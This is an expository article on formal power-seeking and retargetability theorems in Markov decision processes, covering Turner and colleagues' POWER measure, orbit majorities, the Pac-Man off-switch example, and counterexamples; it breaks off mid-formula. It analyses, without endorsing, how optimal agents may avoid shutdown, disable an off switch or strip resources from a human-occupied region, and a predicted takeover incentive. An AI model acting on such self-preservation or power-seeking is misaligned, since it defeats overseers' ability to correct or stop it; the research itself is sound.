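# Power-seeking and retargetability theorems beyond optimal policies in Markov decision processes

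## Decision processes, rewards, and why power might serve many goals

Power-seeking theorems concern actions that serve many different goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) contains the best known one. It covers agents that pursue their goals perfectly in environments with finitely many situations and certain symmetries. For most goals, in a sense the paper defines, such an agent does best by keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown. Retargetability theorems, which followed in 2022, replace perfect action with a weaker assumption, that changing the agent's settings can switch its choice from one option to another.

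These results grew out of an informal argument that an advanced AI with almost any goal would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. The theorems are attempts to work out when that is true.

### A small environment with an off switch

The 2021 theorem uses the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state.

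A simple example is a robot with five states: Start, Off, Hall, Red room and Blue room. It has two actions, left and right. From Start, left leads to Off and right leads to the Hall. From the Hall, left leads to the Red room and right to the Blue room. In Off and in both rooms, either action leaves the robot where it is. Each action here has a certain outcome, though MDPs in general allow random outcomes.

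A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. With two actions and five states, the robot has 2⁵ = 32 policies, but from Start they produce only three courses: go to Off, go through the Hall to Red, or go through the Hall to Blue. These policies never randomise and never change over time, but they are enough for studying what an optimal agent does. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) recall in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that a finite MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind under each of the standards of optimality described below.

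A reward function gives the robot a goal by assigning a number to each state, which the robot collects at every time step it spends there. Turner and colleagues define the environment without rewards so that they can hold it fixed and ask how the best behaviour changes as the rewards vary. Suppose the reward is 1 in the Red room, 0.5 in Off, 0.2 in the Blue room, and 0 in Start and the Hall.

Since the robot goes on collecting for ever, a plain sum of rewards would usually be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward by a further factor of $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, under reward function $R$, is

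$$V_R^\pi(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\;\middle|\; s_0=s\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any chance in the transitions. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. For the robot the sums are short. Going to Off earns 0.5 from the first step onwards, which comes to $0.5\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Going to Red earns 1 from the second step onwards, which comes to $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$.

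| Course from Start | Value at γ = 0.4 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.33 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Hall, then Red | 0.27 | 8.1 | 1 |
| Hall, then Blue | 0.05 | 1.62 | 0.2 |

Switching off and going to Red are equally good at $\gamma = 0.5$. Below that, the robot does best to switch itself off, because Red is a step further away. Above it, Red's higher reward outweighs the delay. The same goal in the same environment can therefore make shutdown optimal or suboptimal, depending only on the discount factor.

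The factors $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ measure how much discounted time the robot spends in its final state. A policy's visit distribution gives this discounted time for every state, and the policy's value is the sum over states of discounted time multiplied by reward.

### Terminal states and average reward

Off, like the Red and Blue rooms, is a terminal state, meaning that every action taken there leads straight back to it. Once the robot reaches Off, it stays there and collects Off's reward at every later step, so nothing in the model makes shutdown bad in itself. A reward function that gives 1 in Off and 0 everywhere else makes immediate shutdown optimal. To conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, Turner and colleagues compare how many reward functions favour it with how many do not.

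Their result on shutdown uses average reward, the long-run mean reward per step. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that this measure ignores anything the agent gains in finite time. The robot's average therefore depends only on the reward of the state where it ends up, and the rewards of Start and the Hall don't affect it.

The discounted sum generally has no finite value at $\gamma = 1$, so comparing it with average reward, which people often describe as the $\gamma = 1$ case, means letting $\gamma$ approach 1 from below. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount rates close enough to 1, and that such a policy also maximises average reward. But a policy that maximises average reward may not be optimal for discount rates close to 1. If Off and Red both give reward 1 and the Hall gives 0, then Off and Red tie on average reward, yet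 Off is strictly better at every $\gamma$ below 1 because the robot gets there a step sooner. Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result for average reward and leave its exact relation to very patient discounting to future work.

Suppose someone draws the five rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. With average reward, Off is the best place to end up only if its reward is higher than both rooms' rewards, which happens one time in three. For the other two thirds of reward functions, the robot does best by going to the Hall. With ten rooms off the Hall, Off would be best only one time in eleven. For a robot with $\gamma$ close to 0, only the next state matters, and Off and the Hall are equally likely to have the higher reward. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language companion to the paper, explains the same structure using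 a choice between eating candy now and waiting for a wider choice of treats.

### The informal thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, posted that year and published the next, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would work to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, preserve themselves and acquire resources. His running example in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript he published as Omohundro (2009), is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so it rates shutdown as a very poor outcome and will try to prevent it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, condensed the argument to say that if the goal is good chess, and off means no chess, then the robot should try to stay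 on.

The conditional is hard to fault, but it depends heavily on its second clause. In MDP terms, a goal about chess is a reward function that gives Off a low reward. Omohundro wanted the conclusion to hold for almost all goals, which requires some reason to think that few goals give Off a high reward, or at least that few rank it above everything the agent could reach by staying on.

The idea's usual name, instrumental convergence, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so one cannot count on a clever machine to have benign aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and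 infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom named five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Even a modest aim can lead an agent to seek resources. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could go on using them to check that it really had made 32, provided that it gave up nothing it valued by checking.

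Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a human-like urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also hedged the thesis more than Omohundro did. An agent that cannot easily acquire resources may not find them worth the effort, and a software agent that can copy itself may place little value on the survival of any one copy. Powerful competitors also complicate the analysis in ways he thought nobody yet understood.

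Neither man put power at the centre. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that later writers did, and that most items on these lists fit under power, because an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue its goals, and resources, information and greater intelligence all add to that power.

### Why a formal version was wanted

By the mid-2010s, some readers found Omohundro's claim obvious and others thought it absurd. Mark Waser had argued that intelligent systems would be drawn towards ethical behaviour, because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Some also suspected, as Turner and colleagues mention at the start of their paper, that the whole worry came from projecting human ambition onto machines.

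The wording of the thesis did not help settle this. Bostrom wrote "almost any intelligent agent" in one sentence and "many intelligent agents" in the formal statement just after it. Neither phrase gives a way to count agents or goals, which a claim about most goals needs.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was the first attempt to state this idea mathematically. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has sent there. Its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Each region contributes to the agent's utility according to its final state, and the agent picks the available strategy with the highest total utility.

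The theorems mainly concern a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that the region's final state adds the same utility whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan within one region that may borrow resources but never uses them up, and that produces something new. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels later return the energy used to make them. The first theorem shows that if a cheap lunch exists in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources free to carry it out, then at least one optimal strategy gathers resources there. The second shows that every optimal strategy gathers resources there if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. The third extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than anything at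 stake within it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells that hold 0, 1 or disorder. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning an ordered cell, which disorders it permanently, or spend a unit to flip a cell between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. They ask the reader to imagine that humans live in one region. If that region has weight zero, and the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as it has cells, every optimal strategy burns it down to at most one ordered cell. Even if the region has some weight, the agent sets its cells to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

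The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes at least one resource-producing action in the region. The agent strips the whole region because of the rules of the Bit Universe. Whether the human-occupied world offers a cheap lunch is a factual question, which the two authors answer by pointing to the energy available on Earth, about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre of land each day. They also concede that the mathematics is easy, that real systems cannot maximise utility exactly, and that the model can represent the agent's death only crudely because the agent stands outside the world it acts on.

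In the companion post, Turner objected that the argument requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as a resource. Utility in the 2016 model depends on the states of regions, and resources matter only through the actions they unlock, but resources are still built into the model. The theorems also don't establish what share of possible goals meets their conditions. Turner and colleagues therefore began with an MDP that had no regions or resources, and measured a state's power, roughly, by how well an optimal agent could do from there on average across many reward functions.

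### What the 2021 theorem assumes

The move to MDPs introduced new assumptions. Later research has relaxed or tested the five most important ones, mostly one at a time.

- The agent behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that policies learned in complex environments are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman. The retargetability results of 2022 drop this assumption, which leaves the question of whether training produces agents that meet the weaker condition.

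- There are finitely many states and actions. This is a real restriction, but also a convenience. A computer can check all 32 of the robot's policies, and the same finiteness makes it possible to search small environments exhaustively for counterexamples and easier to write the proofs in a form that a machine can check.

- The agent sees the state. The robot always knows which of the five states it is in. Most real tasks hide part of the state, and partially observable MDPs exist to model them.

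- A goal is a reward on states, added up over time. A reward of this kind cannot distinguish a robot that switched itself off from one that a person switched off, unless the environment has separate states for the two. Tarsney gives the agent a utility function over final outcomes in a decision tree instead. There is also a deeper objection, that reward in machine learning is a training signal and need not be what the trained agent pursues. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the companion post on these grounds, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment".

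- "Most" means a count over permuted rewards. Take five different numbers and assign them to the robot's five states in all 120 possible ways. With average reward, 40 of the assignments favour Off and 80 favour the Hall. The theorem makes comparisons of this sort for every starting set of numbers, and each assignment gets the same weight. Designers, of course, do not choose goals by shuffling numbers, and Turner and colleagues grant that some assignments are likelier than others in practice. Work from 2023 narrows the count to the goals that fit what an agent did in training.

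## The theorem for optimal policies, 2019–2021

Turner and colleagues switched to counting permuted rewards late in the drafting of their paper. In early drafts, they assumed that each state's reward was an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which let them ask directly how likely a course of action was to be optimal. The earliest draft also assumed a deterministic environment, and Turner concluded there that most far-sighted, optimal agents in the real world would be malign. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 allows for chance in the environment and no longer needs the independent draws. In it, Turner and colleagues also warn that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

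### Visit distributions

The proofs treat a course of action as its visit distribution, the list of discounted times spent in each state. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$, this is

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\left[\mathbf e_{s_t}\right].$$

Here $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ is the vector with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and 0 for every other state. The entries of $\mathbf f$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy. If $\mathbf r$ lists the rewards of the states, the policy's value is $\mathbf f\cdot\mathbf r$.

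Turner and colleagues write $\mathcal F(s)$ for the set of all visit distributions available from $s$. Policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same visit distribution, which is why the robot's 32 policies gave only three courses from Start.

The theorem works by comparing the shapes of these courses, and for that the robot's environment needs one change. In the original, Off is one step from Start and the two rooms are two steps away. Suppose instead that left leads from Start to a new state, Countdown, and that either action there leads to Off. All three final states are now two steps away. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the visit distributions from Start are:

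| Course | Start | Countdown | Off | Hall | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, then Off | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, then Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Hall, then Blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

Swapping the Countdown column with the Hall column, and the Off column with the Red column, turns the course to Off into the course to Red. This matches every course on the left-hand side with one on the right, where only the course to Blue remains unmatched. Most of the paper's results come from finding a swap like this one.

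Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if, for at least one reward function and one discount rate, it is strictly better than every other visit distribution from the same state. All three in the table are non-dominated, since each is strictly best when its final state has reward 1 and every other state has 0. Suppose the Hall had a third door that led to Red or Blue with equal chance. Its visit distribution would be the average of the two lower rows, so its value could never exceed the larger of theirs, and it would be dominated. Removing dominated visit distributions never lowers the best value the agent can attain.

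The discount rate turns out not to affect which courses are non-dominated. Suppose that $R$ is a reward function with optimal value $V_R^*$ at discount rate $\gamma$, and take any other rate $\gamma^*$. Turner and colleagues construct a new reward function,

$$R'(s)=V_R^*(s,\gamma)-\gamma^*\max_a\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[V_R^*(s',\gamma)\right],$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the distribution of next states after action $a$, and show that it has the same optimal policies at $\gamma^*$ as $R$ has at $\gamma$. A course that is strictly best for some goal at one rate is therefore strictly best for some other goal at any other rate.

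### POWER

The paper's measure of power, POWER, averages the best value attainable from a state over many reward functions. Let $\mathcal D$ be a distribution over reward functions, with rewards that stay within some bounds. The POWER of a state is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for starting in $s$, which the agent collects whatever it does. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. Without it, the discounted sum would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

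Three versions of the robot's situation show how this works when rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

- In Off, the robot collects Off's reward for ever. The formula reduces to the average of that one reward, 1/2.

- In the Hall, the robot goes to the better of two rooms and stays there. The formula gives the average of the larger of two uniform rewards, 2/3.

- Now change the rooms so that each sends the robot straight back to the Hall. The robot visits the better room at every odd step and the Hall at every even one. Writing $M$ for the better room's reward and $H$ for the Hall's, the formula gives the average of $(M+\gamma H)/(1+\gamma)$, which is $\left(\tfrac23+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\right)/(1+\gamma)$.

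At $\gamma=0.9$ these are 0.50 for Off, 0.59 for the Hall with rooms that send the robot back, and 0.67 for the Hall with rooms where it can stay. Turner and colleagues get the same three values for three states in their own example. The ordering is intuitive, since a choice the agent can make permanent gives it more control than one it must undo at the next step, and either is better than no choice.

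POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward in the environment. A state has this maximum POWER if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. If the agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of the rewards, so a patient agent has almost equal POWER in both.

Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment, an older measure from Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, which is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe $n$ steps later. Empowerment can depend on the choice of $n$. If the rooms send the robot back to the Hall, a robot that starts in the Hall could be in either of two rooms after one step, but only in the Hall after two, so its empowerment is one bit for odd $n$ and zero for even $n$. POWER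 has no such horizon to choose, although it depends on the discount rate and on $\mathcal D$.

POWER counts every choice an agent could make, including ones it has no means of finding. In the paper's example, some policy leads any given reader to buy a winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to call the reader powerful for that reason. An appendix therefore replaces the optimal policy in the formula with whatever policy the agent would actually come up with for each reward function. In its example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions, and from one state only two of them lead to two of the five possible final states. Under uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that has found the three easy-to-find final states has 3/4, and one that knows all five has 5/6. None of the paper's main theorems use this version, but later work also studied agents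 that fall short of optimal.

### Orbits and the orbit majority

An example in one of the drafts shows why probabilities were a poor foundation. In a small environment with independent uniform rewards, two courses of action are equally likely to be optimal. If the rewards lean towards high values, so that the chance of a reward below $x$ is $x^2$ instead of $x$, one of the courses becomes optimal with probability $(10+3\gamma-3\gamma^2)/20$, or about 0.54 at $\gamma=0.5$. Which course is optimal more often therefore depends on a distribution that nothing in the environment determines. The published theorems are limited to results that hold for every distribution in a wide class, which requires a different sense of "most".

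The orbit of a distribution $\mathcal D$ over reward functions is the set of all distributions obtained by permuting the states, which reassigns the rewards among them. $\mathcal D$ can be any distribution, including one that gives a single reward function probability 1. In the six-state environment, a reward function with six different rewards has an orbit of 720 members, and a reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of six.

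Now let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the probability that right is optimal and the probability that left is. Turner and colleagues write $f_1(\mathcal D)\ge_{\text{most}}f_2(\mathcal D)$ when, in the orbit of every $\mathcal D$ in the class,

$$\left|\{\mathcal D' : f_1(\mathcal D')>f_2(\mathcal D')\}\right|\;\ge\;\left|\{\mathcal D' : f_1(\mathcal D')<f_2(\mathcal D')\}\right|.$$

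This is the orbit majority. Each member of the orbit is one vote, and members on which the two quantities are equal count for neither side. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) restates the earlier theorem with a function that returns 1 if some visit distribution in a given set is optimal for a given reward function, and 0 otherwise. In the orbit of a single reward function, a vote for right is then a reward function that makes some course on the right optimal and none on the left.

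The proofs use a pairing argument because there are infinitely many orbits, so they can't be checked one by one. Suppose one fixed permutation turns every vote for the side with fewer options into a vote for the side with more. A permutation never sends two different members of an orbit to the same place, so each vote for fewer options is paired with a different vote for more options. The side with more options therefore gets at least as many votes. The same permutation works for every orbit, and the votes never need to be counted.

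### More options, more POWER

A set of visit distributions X contains a copy of another set Y if some permutation of the states turns every member of Y into a member of X. The permutation must be its own inverse, so it swaps states in pairs and leaves any others alone. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average.

Proposition 6.6 in the paper shows that a state $s$ has at least as much POWER as a state $s'$ for most reward distributions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1, if the visit distributions available from $s$ contain a copy of the non-dominated ones from $s'$. In the robot's environment, swapping Countdown with the Hall and Off with Red turns the only course from Countdown into one of the two courses from the Hall. The Hall therefore has more POWER than Countdown for at least half the reward distributions in any orbit,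 setting ties aside. The reverse claim fails because the course to Blue is non-dominated and lies outside the copy.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, in the same state $s$. It assumes that the courses open to the agent after $a$ contain a copy of the courses open to it after $a'$. It then makes a separate claim about POWER and about optimality, again at every discount rate:

- If the agent can never return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then for most reward distributions $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$.

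- If the agent, starting from $s$, can reach the states that lie beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of those two actions in $s$ (or an action with the same effect), then for most reward distributions $a$ is at least as likely as $a'$ to be optimal.

Neither claim implies the other, and in some environments the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. For the robot, both hold. Going right at Start tends to lead to more POWER than going left, and it tends to be optimal.

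The proof of the claim about optimality uses the pairing argument, with one extra step to cope with distributions. Write $p_{\mathcal D}(a)$ for the probability that $a$ is optimal in $s$ when $\mathcal D$ supplies the reward function, and $\phi$ for the permutation that makes the copy. Take a reward function that makes $a'$ optimal, and apply $\phi$ to it. The best course after $a'$ now has a twin after $a$ with exactly the old value. Courses that take any other action keep their values, because they never pass through a state that $\phi$ moves. Every course after $a'$ now has the value that its twin after $a$ had before the swap, which was at most the old optimum. So $a$ is optimal for the permuted reward function, and therefore $p_{\mathcal D}(a')\le p_{\phi\cdot\mathcal D}(a)$ for every $\mathcal D$. Since $\phi$ undoes itself, applying this to $\phi\cdot\mathcal D$ gives $p_{\phi\cdot\mathcal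 D}(a')\le p_{\mathcal D}(a)$. Now suppose that $\mathcal D$ is a vote for $a'$. Then

$$p_{\phi\cdot\mathcal D}(a')\;\le\;p_{\mathcal D}(a)\;<\;p_{\mathcal D}(a')\;\le\;p_{\phi\cdot\mathcal D}(a),$$

so $\phi\cdot\mathcal D$ is a vote for $a$, and the pairing is complete.

The robot's original environment, without Countdown, does not meet the requirement of an exact copy, because Off is one step from Start there and no permutation can turn a one-step journey into a two-step one. The conclusion can then fail even though the right-hand side still leads to more final states. For example, if $\gamma=0.1$ and the rewards 1, 0.9995, 0.99, 0 and 0 are distributed over the five states in all 60 distinct ways, going to Off is optimal for 32 of them and going to the Hall for 28. At that discount rate, the Hall's own reward has nine times the weight of all later rewards combined, so the choice of rooms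 beyond it adds very little value.

### Where a patient agent ends up

The paper needs only a weaker kind of symmetry for agents that care about their long-run average reward, because the length of a journey doesn't affect that average. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, a visit distribution multiplied by $1-\gamma$ converges to what Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. Its entries are the fractions of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, so they add up to 1. The robot has three such distributions, with or without Countdown: all the time in Off, all in Red, or all in Blue. An agent that ended up cycling between two states would spend half its time in each. A policy's average reward is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward times its entry in the recurrent state distribution.

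Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, $D$ and $D'$, that the agent can bring about from the same state. If $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, and no other non-dominated recurrent state distribution spends any time in the states that $D$ and $D'$ use, then for most reward distributions, policies with the highest average reward are at least as likely to end up in $D$ as in $D'$. The second assumption ensures that swapping rewards between the states of $D'$ and those of its copy does not affect the other distributions. Otherwise, the swap could make one of them optimal instead of a distribution in $D$. Proposition 6.12 gives a similar comparison for POWER as the discount rate approaches 1.

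Corollary 6.14 is the special case relevant to shutdown. It concerns states in which the agent can stay forever, which include all terminal states. If the agent can reach two such states, $x$ and $y$, with certainty, then for most reward distributions some way of ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be best on average as ending up in $x$. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim is false.

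For individual reward functions, the proof takes a few lines:

1. Take any reward function in an orbit for which staying in $x$ is the only way to get the highest average reward. Staying in $y$ is one of the alternatives, so $x$ must have a higher reward than $y$.

2. Swap the rewards of $x$ and $y$ and leave the others alone. The new reward function belongs to the same orbit, and now $y$ has the higher reward.

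3. Staying in $x$ is no longer best, because staying in $y$ beats it. The agent has only finitely many recurrent state distributions to choose from, so one of the alternatives must be best.

4. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so two different starting points never lead to the same result. The orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions for which $x$ is not best as reward functions for which $x$ alone is best.

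A reward of 1 on one state and 0 on the rest shows why a third state $z$ rules out the reverse claim. Staying in $x$ is the only best outcome when the 1 is on $x$, but it is not best when the 1 is on $y$ or $z$. The orbit therefore contains one reward function for which staying in $x$ is optimal and at least two for which it is not.

The proof uses only one swap. When $x$ has many alternatives, many swaps are available, and the 2022 work uses them to prove majorities of several to one.

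### Pac-Man and the off switch

Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules of movement but ignore its score, so any assignment of rewards to the game's states counts as a possible goal. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final configuration of the board.

Suppose a ghost is closing in from the left and the way to the right is clear. Going left leads to one particular "game over" state. Going right leads to the rest of the game, which contains all the ways of staying alive forever and many other terminal states, one for each other configuration in which a ghost might catch the player. Corollary 6.14 applies with the nearby "game over" state as $x$ and any of the later ones as $y$, so for most reward functions, in the orbit sense, the agent does best on average by avoiding the ghost.

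The early draft proves a general version of the result for the robot and its rooms under independent draws. If every non-dominated course ends with the agent staying in one state forever, then as the discount rate approaches 1, each of those final states becomes equally likely to be the best. If the agent could end up in any of 1,000 such states, the nearest one would be the best for one goal in 1,000.

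The agent in this example goes right because more final states lie in that direction, not because it places special value on staying alive. Many of those final states are other ways of being caught, and a reward function that favours one of them will lead the agent to dodge this ghost and run into a later one. The result also depends on how one models the end of the game. If every capture led to the same blank screen, and the player's only alternatives were loops through several states, there would be no second state to swap with the blank screen and the corollary would not apply.

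An off switch has the same structure, provided that Off is a terminal state and the agent could otherwise reach other states and remain in them. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to seek power whenever someone can shut the agent down or destroy it. In the model, resisting shutdown means taking any course that doesn't end in Off, which need not involve fighting anyone. If there is an easy way to keep running, the agent will take it. If it can keep running only by disabling the switch, it will do that, as long as some final state it could then reach is worth more to it than Off.

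### When "most" is a probability

An orbit majority gives every permutation the same weight, so in general it is not the probability of any outcome. Suppose an engineer draws the six-state robot's rewards independently and uniformly, between 1 and 2 for Off and between 0 and 1 for each of the other five states. A robot that maximises average reward will certainly go to Off.

The orbit of this distribution has six members, one for each state that could receive the higher reward. If that state is Red or Blue, the robot certainly goes to a room. If it is Start, Countdown or the Hall, the higher reward doesn't affect the average, and the robot prefers a room to Off with probability 2/3. A room is therefore more likely than Off in five of the six members, as we would expect from the corollary. The exception is the engineer's distribution, which gives Off the higher reward and makes the robot switch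 itself off every time.

The count and the probability agree in one important case, when the reward distribution treats all states alike. Permuting the states then leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. For such a distribution, $f_1(\mathcal D)\ge_{\text{most}}f_2(\mathcal D)$ means that $f_1(\mathcal D)\ge f_2(\mathcal D)$ (Lemma B.3 in the paper). Independent draws from one distribution are the standard example, so the published theorems still yield statements about probability of the kind that the early drafts made. A draw from such a distribution amounts to choosing a set of rewards and then assigning them to the states at random, so every permutation is equally likely and the probability is an average of the shares in the orbits.

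For any other distribution, the theorem does not determine which member of the orbit applies. Turner has at times put the result more strongly. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that the "vast majority of objective functions" would give a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown, and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The first statement is reasonable as a count of permuted goals in an environment with many final states, though Corollary 6.14 by itself guarantees only that the goals favouring shutdown are not in the majority. The takeover prediction also requires a model of the world in which taking over lets the agent reach final states it otherwise could not, and some reason to think that the goals of actual AI systems resemble a random draw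 from an orbit.

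## Gaps and counterexamples in the 2021 paper

Turner and colleagues point out that optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, even though POWER measures how well an optimal agent can do. In an appendix, they give an environment in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for fewer goals. The example doesn't contradict their main theorems, but it limits what one can infer from them.

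### When more POWER is a detour

From Start, the robot can now go north to a Lounge or northeast to the Hall. It can stay in the Lounge forever or walk on to the Hall. It cannot stay in the Hall, which has doors to the Red and Blue rooms, and once it enters either room it stays there. It can therefore end up in any of three places from the Lounge, and either of two from the Hall.

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma$ approach 1. The POWER of a state is then the average of the highest reward among the final places reachable from that state. The robot goes north only if the Lounge has the highest reward of the three.

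| First move | POWER of the state it leads to | Share of goals for which the move is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| North, to the Lounge | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Northeast, to the Hall | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Turner and colleagues report the same four numbers for their own environment. They computed the POWER values with a program, which they published, for small deterministic MDPs with uniform rewards. The robot's version is simple enough to work out by hand, and at any discount rate. Write $L$ and $H$ for the rewards of the Lounge and the Hall, and $M$ for the reward of the better room. North is optimal exactly when

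$$L\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)H+\gamma M.$$

The left side is the robot's discounted reward per step if it stays in the Lounge, and the right side is the same quantity if it goes through the Hall. The right side averages $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\gamma}{6}$. Since $L$ is uniform and independent of the other rewards, north is optimal with probability $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\gamma}{6}$. The Lounge's POWER is the average of whichever side is larger, or $\tfrac23+\tfrac{\gamma^2}{12}$, while the Hall's is $\tfrac23$. So at every discount rate between 0 and 1, north leads to more POWER but is optimal less than half the time.

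The two measures disagree because POWER averages the size of each gain, whereas the probability of being optimal only counts how often each action is best. For a very patient robot, the Lounge is never worse than the Hall, because both rooms remain within reach. The Lounge is better for a third of goals, by 1/4 on average, which accounts for the difference of 1/12 in POWER. For the other two thirds, the long-run value is the same, so they add nothing to that difference. But going north takes an extra step, which makes northeast the optimal move for these goals, however little the step matters. Turner and colleagues describe this as a difference between the mean optimal value and something closer to a median.

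The disagreement grows with more rooms. If the Hall had ten doors, the Lounge would still have more POWER (11/12 against 10/11), but going there would be optimal for only one goal in eleven. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport to everywhere on Earth except one spot. Taking a moment to upgrade their ability to reach that spot too would give them slightly more power, but for most destinations they would do better to leave at once.

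The calculation with uniform rewards, Proposition B.1, covers one distribution. Proposition B.4 extends the point to orbit majorities. The robot can reach every final place from the Lounge that it can reach from the Hall, so Proposition 6.12 gives the Lounge at least as much POWER for most reward distributions as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It is not true, however, that north is at least as likely as northeast to be optimal for most distributions. Independent uniform rewards have an orbit with only one member, so the inequality would have to hold for that member, but there north is optimal with probability 1/3 and northeast with probability 2/3.

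Theorem 6.13 gives the right answer here. Red and Blue contain a copy of the Lounge, so agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in one of the rooms. The theorem is about where an agent ends up, and Turner and colleagues warn against treating it as a claim about the route. They recommend applying it to a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the first set tends to be optimal for average reward and to seek POWER. North and northeast don't form a fork, because both lead to the rooms.

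Corollary 6.14 implies that a robot with a goal drawn from an orbit will tend not to idle forever at a given spot in a room, but the robot may still walk across that spot. The off state is a special case because a robot that enters it can't leave, so tending not to stay there forever means tending not to enter it.

A footnote in the paper also restricts these comparisons to pairs. If state $x$ has less POWER than $y$ for most distributions, and $y$ has less than $z$ for most distributions, it doesn't follow that most distributions put all three in that order. Two claims that each hold for 60 per cent of an orbit might both hold for only 20 per cent of it.

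Tarsney argues more broadly that in many situations, no notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal will rank the agent's options, so knowing that agents seek power doesn't help predict what they will do. POWER does rank the options once someone has chosen a reward distribution, but the detour shows that this ranking can be a poor predictor of what the agent will choose.

### Power for an agent that can't find the best policy

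In the second appendix, Turner and colleagues measure power for limited agents, such as the reader who can't find the winning lottery ticket. They write $\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)$ for the policy the agent would actually use. Their suboptimal POWER is

$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb E\left[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\right],$$

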